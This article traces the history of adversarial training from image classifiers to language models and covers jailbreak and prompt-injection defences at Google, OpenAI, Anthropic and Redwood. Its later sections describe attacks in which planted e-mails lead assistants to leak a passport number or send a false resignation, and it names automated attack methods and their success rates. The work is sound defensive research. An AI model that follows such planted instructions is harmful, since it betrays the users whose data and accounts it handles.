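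Only three of the 25 organisations that gave a clear answer said they secured their machine-learning systems at all, so adversarial training cannot have been common among them. (The paper's introduction gives the number lacking the right tools as 25 of 28, but its findings give 22 of 25.) Inexperience explains much of this lack of protection. Only five organisations had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning. Many security analysts assumed that libraries such as TensorFlow and PyTorch were already secure against adversarial attacks, so few of these organisations can have considered adversarial training and rejected it.

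*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer, Biggio and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 practitioners anonymously. Twenty-four had seen someone circumvent an AI system, but only five described an attack on machine learning itself, and three of those were evasion. In one, users spammed a recruitment system to improve their job search. The other two were image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. The survey therefore found no clear case of an attacker evading an image classifier.

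Respondents who considered evasion irrelevant mostly said that outsiders could not access the data their model classified (11 replies), that the attack did not apply to their use of the model (10), or that nobody would have a motive (7). Respondents at security companies rated evasion significantly more relevant than other respondents did. Grosse and colleagues recruited partly through their own contacts and online groups, including one for a robustness toolkit, so the sample may overstate interest in the subject. But some respondents may not have noticed successful attacks.

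### A trial at Google

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers tried adversarial training for a deployed product, Magika, and decided against it. Magika is a neural network that identifies a file's type from 1,536 of its bytes. Gmail uses it to help choose a malware scanner for each attachment, so an attacker who fools Magika may get a malicious file sent to the wrong scanner. The ten authors, including Carlini, worked at Google and Google DeepMind.

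Researchers trained a private version of Magika on a mixture of clean files and files with up to 5, 10 or 15 altered bytes. Accuracy on clean files was 99% without adversarial training, but fell to 97% when the model was trained on up to 10 altered bytes and below 90% with up to 15. Even the drop to 97% triples the error rate, which matters in a service with millions of users. Almost every attack also succeeded if it changed more bytes than the training had covered.

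However, the trial only partly tested the min-max method, because the program made its adversarial examples for the public version of Magika rather than the private model it was training. These examples did not adapt to the private model's current weaknesses, unlike those in PGD training.

Google deployed a different defence, which scrambles the input bytes with one round of the AES cipher and a secret key before they reach the network. An attacker can train surrogate models with other keys, but examples made for those surrogates rarely transfer to the deployed model. Even with 512 surrogates, an attacker had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. The scrambling takes less than a microsecond per file. An attacker who obtained the key and the weights could still fool the model, but Nasr and colleagues only wanted Magika to no longer be the weakest part of the system.

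### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

Image classifiers had shown the same loss of clean accuracy. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and three MIT colleagues, including Mądry, constructed a problem in which no training method can achieve robustness without this loss.

Each input has a label y, either +1 or −1. One strong feature, x₁, equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Each input also has d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

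Suppose d is 10,000 and η is 0.03. A single weak feature predicts the label correctly 51% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so a classifier that uses the average is correct 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change each feature by 0.06 can move the average's mean to −0.03y, which makes this classifier wrong 99.9% of the time. The same change is too small to flip the sign of x₁, which is always 1 or −1, so a classifier that uses only x₁ is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

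Combining the two kinds of feature does not help much. In 5% of clean inputs, x₁ points to the wrong label and the weak features point to the right one. A classifier that is 99% accurate on clean inputs gets at most 1% of them wrong, so it must follow the weak features in at least four fifths of that 5%. Under attack, the weak features point to the wrong label, while x₁ is still right 95% of the time. The two situations are indistinguishable to the classifier, so it again follows the weak features at least four fifths of the time. Its robust accuracy is at most one fifth of 95%, or 19%.

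In general, if x₁ is right with probability p and the clean error rate is δ, robust accuracy is at most δ × p/(1 − p). With p = 0.95, this gives the following limits:

| Clean accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 95% | 95% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 99% | 19% |
| 99.9% | 1.9% |

More training data cannot raise these limits, because the conflict is in the problem itself. But Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could improve clean accuracy when training data was scarce, especially on handwritten digits. This is consistent with what Kurakin and colleagues suspected, that adversarial training helps mainly when a network would otherwise overfit.

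Some evidence suggests that accuracy and robustness also conflict in ordinary classifiers. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 existing ImageNet models and found that the more accurate ones tended to be easier to fool. According to its fitted curve for L-infinity attacks, the change an attacker must make to an image shrinks by about two thirds as accuracy rises from 60% to 80%.

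### Do photographs contain such features?

The MIT problem is artificial, but the relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues suggested that real images also contain useful patterns that a small change can reverse. In that experiment, a network trained on altered photographs with random labels learned to classify ordinary ones.

One objection was that the alterations might have added faint traces of features that people can see. Gabriel Goh measured this leakage and found that it could account for a small part of the accuracy. But Ilyas and colleagues had also run a version in which the visible features were misleading. They chose each new label according to the original class, so every cat, for example, might be altered and labelled "dog". A network that learned to recognise the visible animal would then misclassify ordinary photographs. The trained network still classified 43.7% of them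 correctly, compared with the 10% expected by chance.

They also tried to remove the fragile features. For each training photograph, they altered an unrelated photograph until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network gave nearly the same values for it as for the training photograph. The altered image then had the training photograph's features that the robust network used, while any other features came from the unrelated photograph and carried no information about the label. A new network trained on these images in the ordinary way, without adversarial examples, was fairly robust.

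These experiments show that useful but fragile features exist, but they do not show that every adversarial example depends on them. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that did not transfer to other networks and from which a new network could not learn. Fragile features also do not make a loss of accuracy inevitable. Ilyas and colleagues describe a similar problem in which a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, but only robust training finds it.

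Lost accuracy is therefore a good explanation for some decisions, including Google's, but the loss can be reduced. By 2024 the best robust CIFAR-10 network had 93.7% clean accuracy, within about two points of ordinary networks, though it required far more computation and training images. The loss can also be much larger for particular objects than it is on average. *A.I. Robustness* (2022), a survey, cites studies in which adversarial training made accuracy differ more between classes.

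### Attackers have easier options

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues doubted that most of this research addressed a real security problem. Four of the five, including Goodfellow, worked at Google Brain, and Ryan Adams was at Princeton. They counted more than fifty recent defence papers in which the attacker was given a randomly chosen image and could change it only slightly. They looked for a real system whose attackers would be restricted in this way, but found no convincing example.

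Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to evade automatic copyright checks, but can crop the picture because viewers will tolerate it. A spammer can design an image from scratch, and a thief with a stolen phone can show its camera anything. The task limits what each attacker can do, but none of them has to stay within a small distance of some original image.

Many papers justified their defences with the example of a stop sign altered to fool self-driving cars. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could knock the sign over or put a bag over it. Either attack takes no knowledge of machine learning and works on any classifier. Carmakers also have to prepare for missing signs because the wind blows some down. A classifier that resists tiny changes but misreads ordinary signs more often may make the car less safe.

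Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion from how attackers behave. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, they argued that attackers use simple tactics against machine-learning systems, and that security staff have therefore given adversarial defences a low priority. Two of their three case studies concerned phishing websites. The paper grew out of a seminar in July 2022 that opened with Grosse's talk on her survey. Its six authors came from the University of Liechtenstein, King's College London, Meta, Norton and the company Robust Intelligence.

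Researchers in network intrusion detection, which looks for attacks in network traffic, have reached similar conclusions. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) notes that Apruzzese and colleagues could not identify any real attacker who computed gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) adds that outsiders normally have no access to a detector's gradients, and that most defences against such attacks are resource-intensive and bring little benefit in this field.

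But successful attacks may go unnoticed, and attackers may use simple tricks only while they work. The Gmail study shows that a gradient attack can sometimes be the easier option. With Google's permission, Nasr and colleagues used one to get a malicious PDF past Gmail's defences. Google had published Magika, so they had its exact weights, and fooling it was easier than fooling the specialised scanner behind it. They also had to remove the file's extension, which might make a recipient less likely to open it. Google considered the weakness serious enough to change the product.

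### Small changes as a scientific test

Carlini and colleagues argued that a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against realistic ones too. Testing with small changes can therefore expose a weak model, but passing such a test does not show that a system is secure.

Small changes are also useful for studying what a network has learned, whether or not an attacker would use them. If a change that people cannot see reverses a network's answer, the network must be relying on something people do not see in the picture. Gilmer and colleagues expressly excluded such research from their criticism.

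Tsipras and colleagues found that robust networks rely on more recognisable features. They computed the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel, which shows the parts of an image that most affect the answer. In robust networks, these parts matched what people see in the picture much better than in ordinary networks. They could also use a robust network to turn an image of one class gradually into a plausible image of another.

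Ilyas and colleagues concluded that an explanation of a network's decisions cannot be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network unless training discourages the network from using patterns that people cannot see. If a classifier recognises a dog partly by such patterns, an explanation that mentions only ears and fur leaves out part of the reason.

*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical study, takes the same experiments as evidence that the hidden patterns carry real information about the world and should not be dismissed as noise. On that view, a developer who removes them with adversarial training gives up some features that help predict the label in favor of more human-like ones.

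### Protection against one kind of change

Adversarial training also requires the developer to decide in advance what an attacker can do, and a model that resists one kind of change may be no better against another. The table compares the four-feature classifier from the background section with the simpler one that used only the first feature, and shows how large a change has to be before it can flip each label:

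| Distance | Four features | First feature only |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 0.044 | 0.10 |
| L2 | 0.082 | 0.10 |
| L1 | 0.117 | 0.10 |

The simpler classifier is more than twice as robust when changes are measured by L-infinity, but a smaller change can fool it when they are measured by L1, because it now depends entirely on one feature. The MIT group's digit network, trained only with a per-pixel limit, had a similar weakness under L2 limits.

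Everyday changes to an image can fall outside all the usual perturbation budgets. People hardly notice when a camera moves enough to shift the picture by one pixel, but a pixel at a sharp edge may go from black to white. That is a change of 255 brightness levels, while the usual CIFAR-10 budget allows 8. Gilmer and colleagues also cite an experiment in which moving one object around the background of a picture sometimes made a detector miss or mislabel other objects.

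Developers can train against several kinds of change at once, as in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, but they still have to list those changes beforehand. Tsipras and colleagues accept that the right set of changes depends on the application. Nobody has a complete list for an image classifier that has to work outdoors. The lack of a list is a more lasting obstacle than lost accuracy, because developers cannot work out which changes to include by using more computation.

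### Malware, web attacks and a verdict from 2025

In some security applications, attackers have fewer possible changes to choose from. In his October 2025 talk, Biggio said that hardening a model on its own may still help when the inputs have few dimensions and attackers face tight constraints. With few dimensions, an attacker has fewer small effects to add up, and the constraints rule out many changes. One of his examples is Sec-SVM, the Android malware detector that limits the size of each weight.

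Another example concerns SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a website's input fields. The attacker can disguise a command only in ways that still let it run on the database. ModSecurity, a firewall for websites, looks for such commands using a standard set of rules. Biggio reports that adding machine learning raised ModSecurity's detection rate from 60% to more than 95%, and that robust training raised robustness to adversarial SQL injections from 40% to more than 90%.

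The second gain is much larger than any recent one for image classifiers, but the talk omits how much the attackers could change and how the robust version affected ordinary detection. Both this system and Sec-SVM came from research projects, so their results show that the method can work in these fields but don't show whether companies have adopted it.

Biggio summarized the field as "still small progress after 20+ years" and attributed this to the difficulty of reliable evaluation. He called its standard tasks "toy problems" with a clear mathematical formulation. The same month, Nasr and colleagues wrote that researchers had failed to solve the problem of adversarial examples despite more than a decade of work.

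PGD training had met its designers' claims by withstanding years of attacks within its stated perturbation budgets, and later versions had improved on it. But it had not produced an image classifier that could resist any attack, and most companies had little reason to pay for anything less. By the time of Biggio's talk, much of the field had turned to language models, where he considered the attacks more realistic but security harder to define.

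## 2019–2026: Adversarial training in language models

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that the rest of the network processes. An attacker can raise a pixel's value from 0.50 to 0.54 and still have a valid picture, but there is no token halfway between two others. As *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) explains, splitting text into tokens is not differentiable, so an attacker cannot simply follow the gradient from one prompt to a slightly better one.

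Text also has no natural counterpart to ε. Changing every pixel in a photo of a cat by a few brightness levels usually leaves the cat recognizable. In a sentence, adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning, and a complete rewrite may preserve it. In *FreeLB*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) noted that even with a strong language model to suggest replacement words, it was unclear how to ensure, without asking people, that an altered sentence kept its label.

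Chatbots also changed what counts as wrong output, since an accurate answer can still violate the developer's policy. A jailbreak is a prompt that a user writes to make a model produce output its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in an e-mail, web page or other material, and the model follows them instead of doing what the user asked. Some developers also use "prompt injection" for a user's attempts to override the developer's instructions, and call the planted kind "indirect".

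Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) point out in *HarmBench* that adversarial training has a different purpose in chatbots than in image classifiers. In an image classifier, it makes the output change less when a training image is altered slightly. Someone attacking a chatbot can write any prompt from scratch, so training has to prevent certain outputs whatever the input. Such a prompt is an adversarial example only in Goodfellow's later, broader sense, because the attacker has not altered an existing input.

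### Small changes to embeddings, for accuracy

The first methods avoided the problem of discrete tokens by changing the embeddings. Takeru Miyato and others had done this by 2017, and Zhu and colleagues, from the University of Maryland and Microsoft, applied it to large language models. They ran PGD on a sentence's embeddings and limited the total L2 norm of the change. The changed embeddings usually match no real words, so nobody could type them as input, but Zhu and colleagues used them only for their effect on training.

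They called this attacker "strictly stronger" than one who edits text, because it can change embeddings in ways that no text can. But it is strictly stronger only if its budget also covers real word replacements, and replacing one word may move an embedding much farther than a small budget allows.

FreeLB is a variant of free training that keeps the weights fixed for K attack steps, averages the weight gradients from those steps and then makes one update, whereas free training updates the weights after every step. With K = 3, this works like training on a batch three times as large, in which each sentence appears three times with a different change each time.

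On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, FreeLB raised the score of the language model BERT from 78.3 to 79.4 and that of the larger RoBERTa from 88.5 to 88.8. These gains were small, but adversarial training had usually made image classifiers less accurate.

Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*, also at Microsoft, moved the method to pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from unlabelled text. BERT learns by guessing hidden words. Often several words would fit, so training it to give one "correct" word under attack makes little sense. Liu and colleagues instead used Miyato's virtual adversarial training, which penalises any change in the model's own output:

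loss(f(x), y) + α × max loss(f(x + δ), f(x)) over all permitted δ

They set α to 10 for pre-training and took only one gradient step per attack. Pre-training BERT took ten days on 16 GPUs. Because each adversarial step took about 1.5 times as long as an ordinary one, they also trained an ordinary BERT for 60% more steps as a comparison:

| Model | Question answering (SQuAD 1.1) | Question answering (SQuAD 2.0) | Inference between sentences (MNLI) |
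|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 88.5 | 76.5 | 84.5 |
| BERT, trained longer | 89.6 | 77.8 | 85.0 |
| BERT, adversarial pre-training | 90.8 | 80.2 | 85.8 |

Longer training accounts for up to half of each gain. Liu and colleagues also reported better robustness, but they tested it on fixed sets of difficult questions rather than against an attacker who could adapt to the trained model. The permitted change to each embedding value was also tiny, at 0.00001.

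In *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models* (2022), Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues from the Qatar Computing Research Institute compared methods of adversarial training. They found that training on changed embeddings significantly improved performance on new text, while training on changed text gave better robustness.

The extra computation FreeLB needs still limits its use. In a 2026 language-processing contest, one team got the same score on a small model with FreeLB as with a simpler consistency penalty (*HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, 2026). When the team moved to a larger model, it kept the penalty and dropped FreeLB because FreeLB requires extra passes through the network.

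### Redwood Research's injury detector

Redwood Research, a non-profit in Berkeley, wanted to prevent rare failures that would be catastrophic in a powerful AI system. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, used a harmless stand-in. A language model added one sentence to short pieces of fan fiction, and a classifier had to block every continuation in which a character got hurt. The attacker could write anything and did not have to stay close to an existing text.

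No program could reliably judge whether someone got hurt, so Redwood paid contractors to label the texts and to attack the classifier. The first training set had 166,210 labelled texts. Three rounds of attack then added new training examples:

1. Contractors wrote 1,492 texts by hand, about half of which described injuries, while watching the classifier's score.
2. The language model GPT-3 paraphrased successful attacks, which gave 12,514 more.
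3. Contractors wrote another 4,904 with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the score.

The tool used the gradient of the score with respect to each embedding to find influential words, much as the Cagliari group had used gradients to choose keywords for PDFs. With this tool, a person made the final change and checked that the text still described an injury.

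Ziegler and colleagues removed one ordinary text for every adversarial one they added, to compare classifiers fairly. After all three rounds, adversarial texts made up about 11% of the training set. Contractors took longer to find a new failure, with the average time rising from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. The remaining failures also tended to be less obvious, such as injuries that a text only implied.

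The training made no measurable difference on ordinary story continuations, where the original and final classifiers each missed 2 of 2,447 injuries. Both used a very strict threshold that also blocked about a quarter of harmless texts, but this hardly affected story quality because the generator could try again.

Doubling an attacker's work was an improvement, but a contractor could still find a failure in under half an hour. This fell far short of the reliability Redwood wanted for systems where one failure could be catastrophic.

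### A pool of prompts that keeps changing

By 2023 researchers had an automatic attack on chatbots called GCG, which uses gradients to choose candidate token replacements and then tests them. It was too slow for ordinary adversarial training because generating one adversarial prompt took about 20 minutes on a high-end GPU, even for a model with seven billion weights.

Mazeika and colleagues solved this with R2D2, a training method they published with the HarmBench test suite. Most of the team came from the University of Illinois and the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit; others came from Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Microsoft. R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts. At each training step, it picks eight, improves each with five GCG steps against the current model, and updates the model's weights. It resets a fifth of the pool after every 50 updates.

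The team credited free training for the idea of carrying attacks over from one step to the next, but the method also resembles the pool of adversarial digits that Szegedy and colleagues used in 2013. Generating eight new prompts at each of the 500 steps would have taken about 1,300 GPU-hours, while the whole R2D2 run took 128.

The loss has three parts. If p is the probability that the model gives to the harmful text the attack aims for, and q is the probability of a fixed refusal, the loss is

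−log(1 − p) − log q + ordinary loss on harmless conversations

The first term is about 2.3 when p is 0.9 and about 0.01 when p is 0.01. The last term keeps the model useful, since a model that refused everything would do well on the first two.

GCG succeeded against the resulting model 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat, a model of similar size that Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests. Across a wider range of attacks, however, the average success rate was lower against two Llama 2 models than against the R2D2 model. R2D2 improved resistance to every attack tested, but it helped less against attacks unlike GCG, including some that use another language model to rewrite the prompt.

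Gradient masking may explain part of the result against GCG, since several of the attacks that still worked well do not use gradients. But masking alone would hardly explain an improvement against all of them. The R2D2 model also lost some general ability. It scored 6.0 on a conversation test, compared with 6.5 for a similar model, though Mazeika and colleagues describe this as preserving performance.

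### Attacking the hidden layers

Latent adversarial training changes a model's internal activations, so developers don't have to search for prompts that make it misbehave. In a transformer, the usual design for language models, these activations form the residual stream, a list of numbers for each token that every layer reads and adds to.

*Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, by Stephen Casper of MIT and others, tested the method on models with up to seven billion weights. The tests included "trojans", harmful behaviours that someone has hidden in a model and that appear only in response to a particular trigger. The hope is that changing the residual stream can produce the same behaviour as the trigger, so that a developer who doesn't know the trigger can still train the model not to behave that way.

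*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) gives the min-max formula. Let f be the layers below the attack, g the layers above it, y a harmless answer to the prompt x, and ỹ a harmful one:

minimise over θ: max [ L(g(f(x) + δ), y) − L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ) ] over all δ with ‖δ‖₂ < 6

Suppose the harmless answer has a loss of 0.1 and the harmful one a loss of 6. The difference is −5.9, and the model will almost certainly give the harmless answer. If a change to the residual stream raises the harmless answer's loss to 4 and lowers the harmful one's to 0.5, the difference becomes 3.5 and the harmful answer is much more likely. Training adjusts the weights to prevent any permitted change from doing this. The attack used 16 PGD steps on the embeddings and three deeper layers, and training ran for 500 steps.

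Szegedy and colleagues trained networks on adversarial examples for hidden layers in 2013, though their goal was to improve accuracy at recognizing digits. Between 2013 and 2024, others applied the idea to image classifiers. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) cites a 2019 paper on the hidden layers of adversarially trained networks.

Researchers disagree about where in the model it is best to attack. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) attacked only the fourth layer of a Llama 2 model and compared this with attacks on its embeddings. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) attacked four layers, at about 20%, 45%, 70% and 90% of the network's depth, in three open models with seven to nine billion weights. Its training was meant to stop leaks of protected information,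 and its loss, like R2D2's, includes a term that penalizes the unwanted output.

A limit on changes to the residual stream is harder to interpret than a limit on changes to pixels. Some changes with a length below 6 may not correspond to any prompt, and some prompts may shift the residual stream by more than 6. A model that withstands a latent attack is therefore not guaranteed to withstand any particular set of prompts, and tests with real prompts are still necessary.

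### Do larger models resist attacks without special training?

Mazeika and colleagues found no pattern of larger models being harder to attack in six families of models with 7 to 70 billion weights, although an earlier study had suggested one. Increasing model size therefore did not appear to remove the need for adversarial training. Attack success rates were similar within a family and very different between families, which suggests that training data and methods matter much more than size. The main exception was copyrighted text, which the largest models reproduced more often, probably because small models could not recite it.

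*Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness* (2024), by researchers at the non-profit FAR AI, similarly found that without a defence, making text classifiers larger brought little or no consistent improvement in robustness. Larger models learned more from adversarial training, but the group's later work found that attackers gained more from additional computation than defenders did at every model size tested.

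Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* that models better at following instructions were sometimes easier to attack, because they also followed the attacker's instructions better.

### Google trains Gemini on planted instructions

University and non-profit groups had trained open models with at most about nine billion weights and published their settings. Companies applied adversarial training to the models they sell, where an attack can harm users directly. Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied Gemini as an assistant that can read a user's e-mail and call other software. In one scenario, an attacker sends the user an e-mail with hidden instructions. When the user asks Gemini to summarize the inbox, it sends the user's passport number to the attacker.

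They first attacked a version of Gemini 2.0 without defences. In every scenario, at least one of three automated attacks found a text that worked in more than 70% of new conversations, and a highly successful text cost less than $10 to make. For Gemini 2.5 they then built a training set in three steps:

1. Generate varied conversations in which the model uses tools and has access to private information.
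2. Run the attacks to produce thousands of planted instructions that work.
3. Pair each attack with a response that ignores it and does what the user asked.

They fine-tuned the model on these pairs and also used reinforcement learning, which rewards good behaviour instead of supplying the correct answer. To check that the model had learned more than a few cases, they included the e-mail tool in training and left out the calendar tool. They then ran new attacks designed against each model. The table gives the success rate of the best text each attack found:

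| Tool | Attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-mail | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| E-mail | Actor-critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| E-mail | Beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | Actor-critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar | Beam search | 98.6% | 0% |

The average attack success rate fell from 89.4% to 42.1%, a drop of about 47 percentage points that Shi and colleagues report as 47%. Most of the improvement was against beam search, which adds random tokens. TAP and actor-critic use another language model to write natural sentences, and Shi and colleagues suspect that Gemini 2.5 was more responsive to these sentences because it is more capable.

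In a less demanding test, on 1,799 prompts containing attacks designed for Gemini 2.0, the attack success rate fell from 92% to 18%. Shi and colleagues write that they would have overestimated the model's robustness if they had stopped at that test.

Warning the model in its prompt not to reveal private information sometimes reduced attack success more than adversarial training did. On the calendar task, the warning reduced TAP's success rate to 10.8% against Gemini 2.0, and from 94.6% to 6.2% against Gemini 2.5. But a user may want the model to share private information, such as a passport number with an airline, so a blanket warning is hard to use in a real product.

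The team reports that adversarial training did not noticeably reduce Gemini's general performance, and disputes the common view that such training always makes models worse. The evidence is limited because the report mainly cites a good score on a public leaderboard, and that score also reflects every other change between versions.

The method was also looser than PGD training. Shi and colleagues use "adversarial training" to mean any training on adversarial data, and they fine-tuned on attacks prepared in advance. They trace the underlying weakness to the adversarial examples described by the Cagliari group and by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, and agree with earlier researchers that training alone cannot fully remove it.

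### OpenAI's automated attackers

OpenAI faced the same problem with Atlas, a web browser whose agent can click, type and send messages for the user. When the browser launched in October 2025, the company's security chief, Dane Stuckey, said OpenAI had trained the model with rewards for ignoring malicious instructions, but called prompt injection an "unsolved security problem" (Fortune, 2025).

That December, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described a language model that the company had trained by reinforcement learning to write prompt injections, as a way of looking for new attacks. This model can try a draft on a simulated browser agent, read the agent's reasoning and revise the draft before submitting it. In one demonstration, a planted e-mail made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked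 for an out-of-office reply.

OpenAI then trained the browser agent on such attacks, prioritizing those that still worked, and released the new version to all Atlas users. In its announcement, the company called this adversarial training but gave no failure rates, so outsiders cannot judge how much it helped.

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (July 2026) describes an attacking model trained by self-play, in which the attacker and defenders learn at the same time. The attacker earns a reward for causing a failure, and the defenders earn one for resisting the attack and completing the user's task. This is closer to the min-max idea than Google's fine-tuning set is, because the attacks change as the defenders improve. After this training, OpenAI used GPT-Red to generate attacks for training its main model, GPT-5.6.

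OpenAI trained GPT-Red with as much computation as some of its largest post-training runs, whereas R2D2, an academic method, took 16 hours on eight GPUs. In a test against the older GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human attackers in 13%.

GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, in which the attacker tries to override higher-priority instructions. OpenAI tested it on scenarios kept out of training, but with the same attacker used in training. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had likewise tested their model against FGSM, the attack they had trained it on. For one class of attack that an early version of GPT-Red found, OpenAI reports only that the success rate fell from above 95% on GPT-5.1 to below 10%. Particular attacks can therefore succeed much more often than a very low average failure rate suggests.

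OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) again mentions adversarial training with GPT-Red. Resistance to indirect prompt injections rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. Resistance to attempts to override higher-priority instructions reached 99.99%.

The system card's jailbreak tests are a better check of whether robustness carries over to new attacks. Half of the fixed prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used for training. In another test, attackers could adapt over several messages, and the model passed only if it resisted every attempt within a given budget. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of cyberattack jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company credits the progress on jailbreaks to "new robustness safety training techniques", which could mean adversarial training or other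 methods.

### One attempt or two hundred

An attacker can usually try more than once, and 200 independent attempts, each with a 0.21% chance of success, would give a 34% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent. According to Superalign, a blog that reproduces results from Anthropic's tests, prompt injections against an agent that used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to operate a computer's screen worked 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200. If those attempts had been independent, the rate would have passed 98% after 20, so nearly every attempt must have failed in some scenarios.

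Additional safeguards reduced the attack success rate within 200 attempts to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, no attacks succeeded, with or without safeguards. Superalign lists safety training, training to refuse, classifiers and specialised monitors among Anthropic's defences, so these figures do not isolate the effect of adversarial training. They also cannot be compared directly with OpenAI's, because the attackers, tasks and ways of counting differ.

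Published defences had meanwhile done badly in independent tests, much as image defences had in 2018. In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities, including Carlini and Tramèr, tested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Some of these defences relied on training the model. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, and the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

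### Filters and longer reasoning

Because training doesn't stop every attack, companies also add separate classifiers. Anthropic published a prominent version, *Constitutional Classifiers*, in January 2025. One classifier checks the user's prompt, and another checks the answer as the model writes it. Anthropic trained them on examples that a language model generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, including some in the style of known jailbreaks. In Anthropic's automated test, the share of jailbreaks that worked fell from 86% to 4.4%. The classifiers increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate for ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points.

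Like Redwood's injury filter, this design uses a separate classifier instead of changing the main model. A developer can update such a filter without retraining the model, but an attacker can design prompts to get past it. Shi and colleagues tested eight added defences, including filters, and found that attacks adapted to the defence did at least as well as ordinary ones in 16 of 24 cases. One filter flagged text to which a language model assigned a low probability. Even when this filter was set to allow false alarms on 1% of harmless texts, the best attack succeeded more than 90% of the time.

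OpenAI added classifiers to GPT-5.6 that examine the model's internal activations to detect cyber abuse. It also trains models to distinguish trusted from untrusted instructions, an approach it calls the instruction hierarchy, but describes robustness to prompt injection as a "hard, open problem".

Another alternative is to let a model reason longer before it answers. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-author of the 2013 paper on adversarial examples, led a study of this at OpenAI, *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (January 2025). He and his colleagues gave two of OpenAI's reasoning models more computation at run time, without adversarial training for the tasks they tested. For many attacks, the success rate fell toward zero as the models reasoned longer. Important exceptions included requests for which the policy was ambiguous, where an attacker could word the request so that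 the forbidden answer seemed allowed.

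## 2013–2026: People, funding and computing power

Several researchers who wrote the early papers moved from universities to AI companies. Ian Goodfellow changed employers most often. He was at the University of Montreal in 2013, at Google by the end of 2014, at OpenAI in 2016 and back at Google in 2017. In 2019 he went to Apple. The Verge's *Apple has poached another of Google's top AI researchers* described the move as part of a battle between technology companies for talent. He resigned as Apple's director of machine learning in 2022 because the company would not let staff keep working remotely full time. He then joined DeepMind, according to *Apple Machine Learning Director Who Left Over Office Return Policy Joins Google* (2022), which cites Bloomberg. Wikipedia lists him there as a research scientist.

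Wojciech Zaremba, who had proposed the 2013 paper to Christian Szegedy while at New York University, later co-founded OpenAI. According to the technology newsletter Sources, he led the company's early robotics work and later helped start its work on model personality and reasoning. In 2025 he returned to adversarial examples after more than a decade, with a study of longer reasoning as a defence. In March 2026 he moved to the company's non-profit foundation as head of "AI resilience" (Fortune, 2026). Szegedy stayed at Google until 2023, when he helped found Elon Musk's company xAI. He left xAI in 2025 to work on software that writes and checks mathematical proofs.

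### Mądry's three years at OpenAI, and his return

Aleksander Mądry joined OpenAI in 2023, six years after his group's paper on PGD training. According to Palazzolo's *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*, he set up the Preparedness team, which evaluated models for "catastrophic risks" before release. Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026) lists cyberattacks, biological threats and models acting on their own among those risks.

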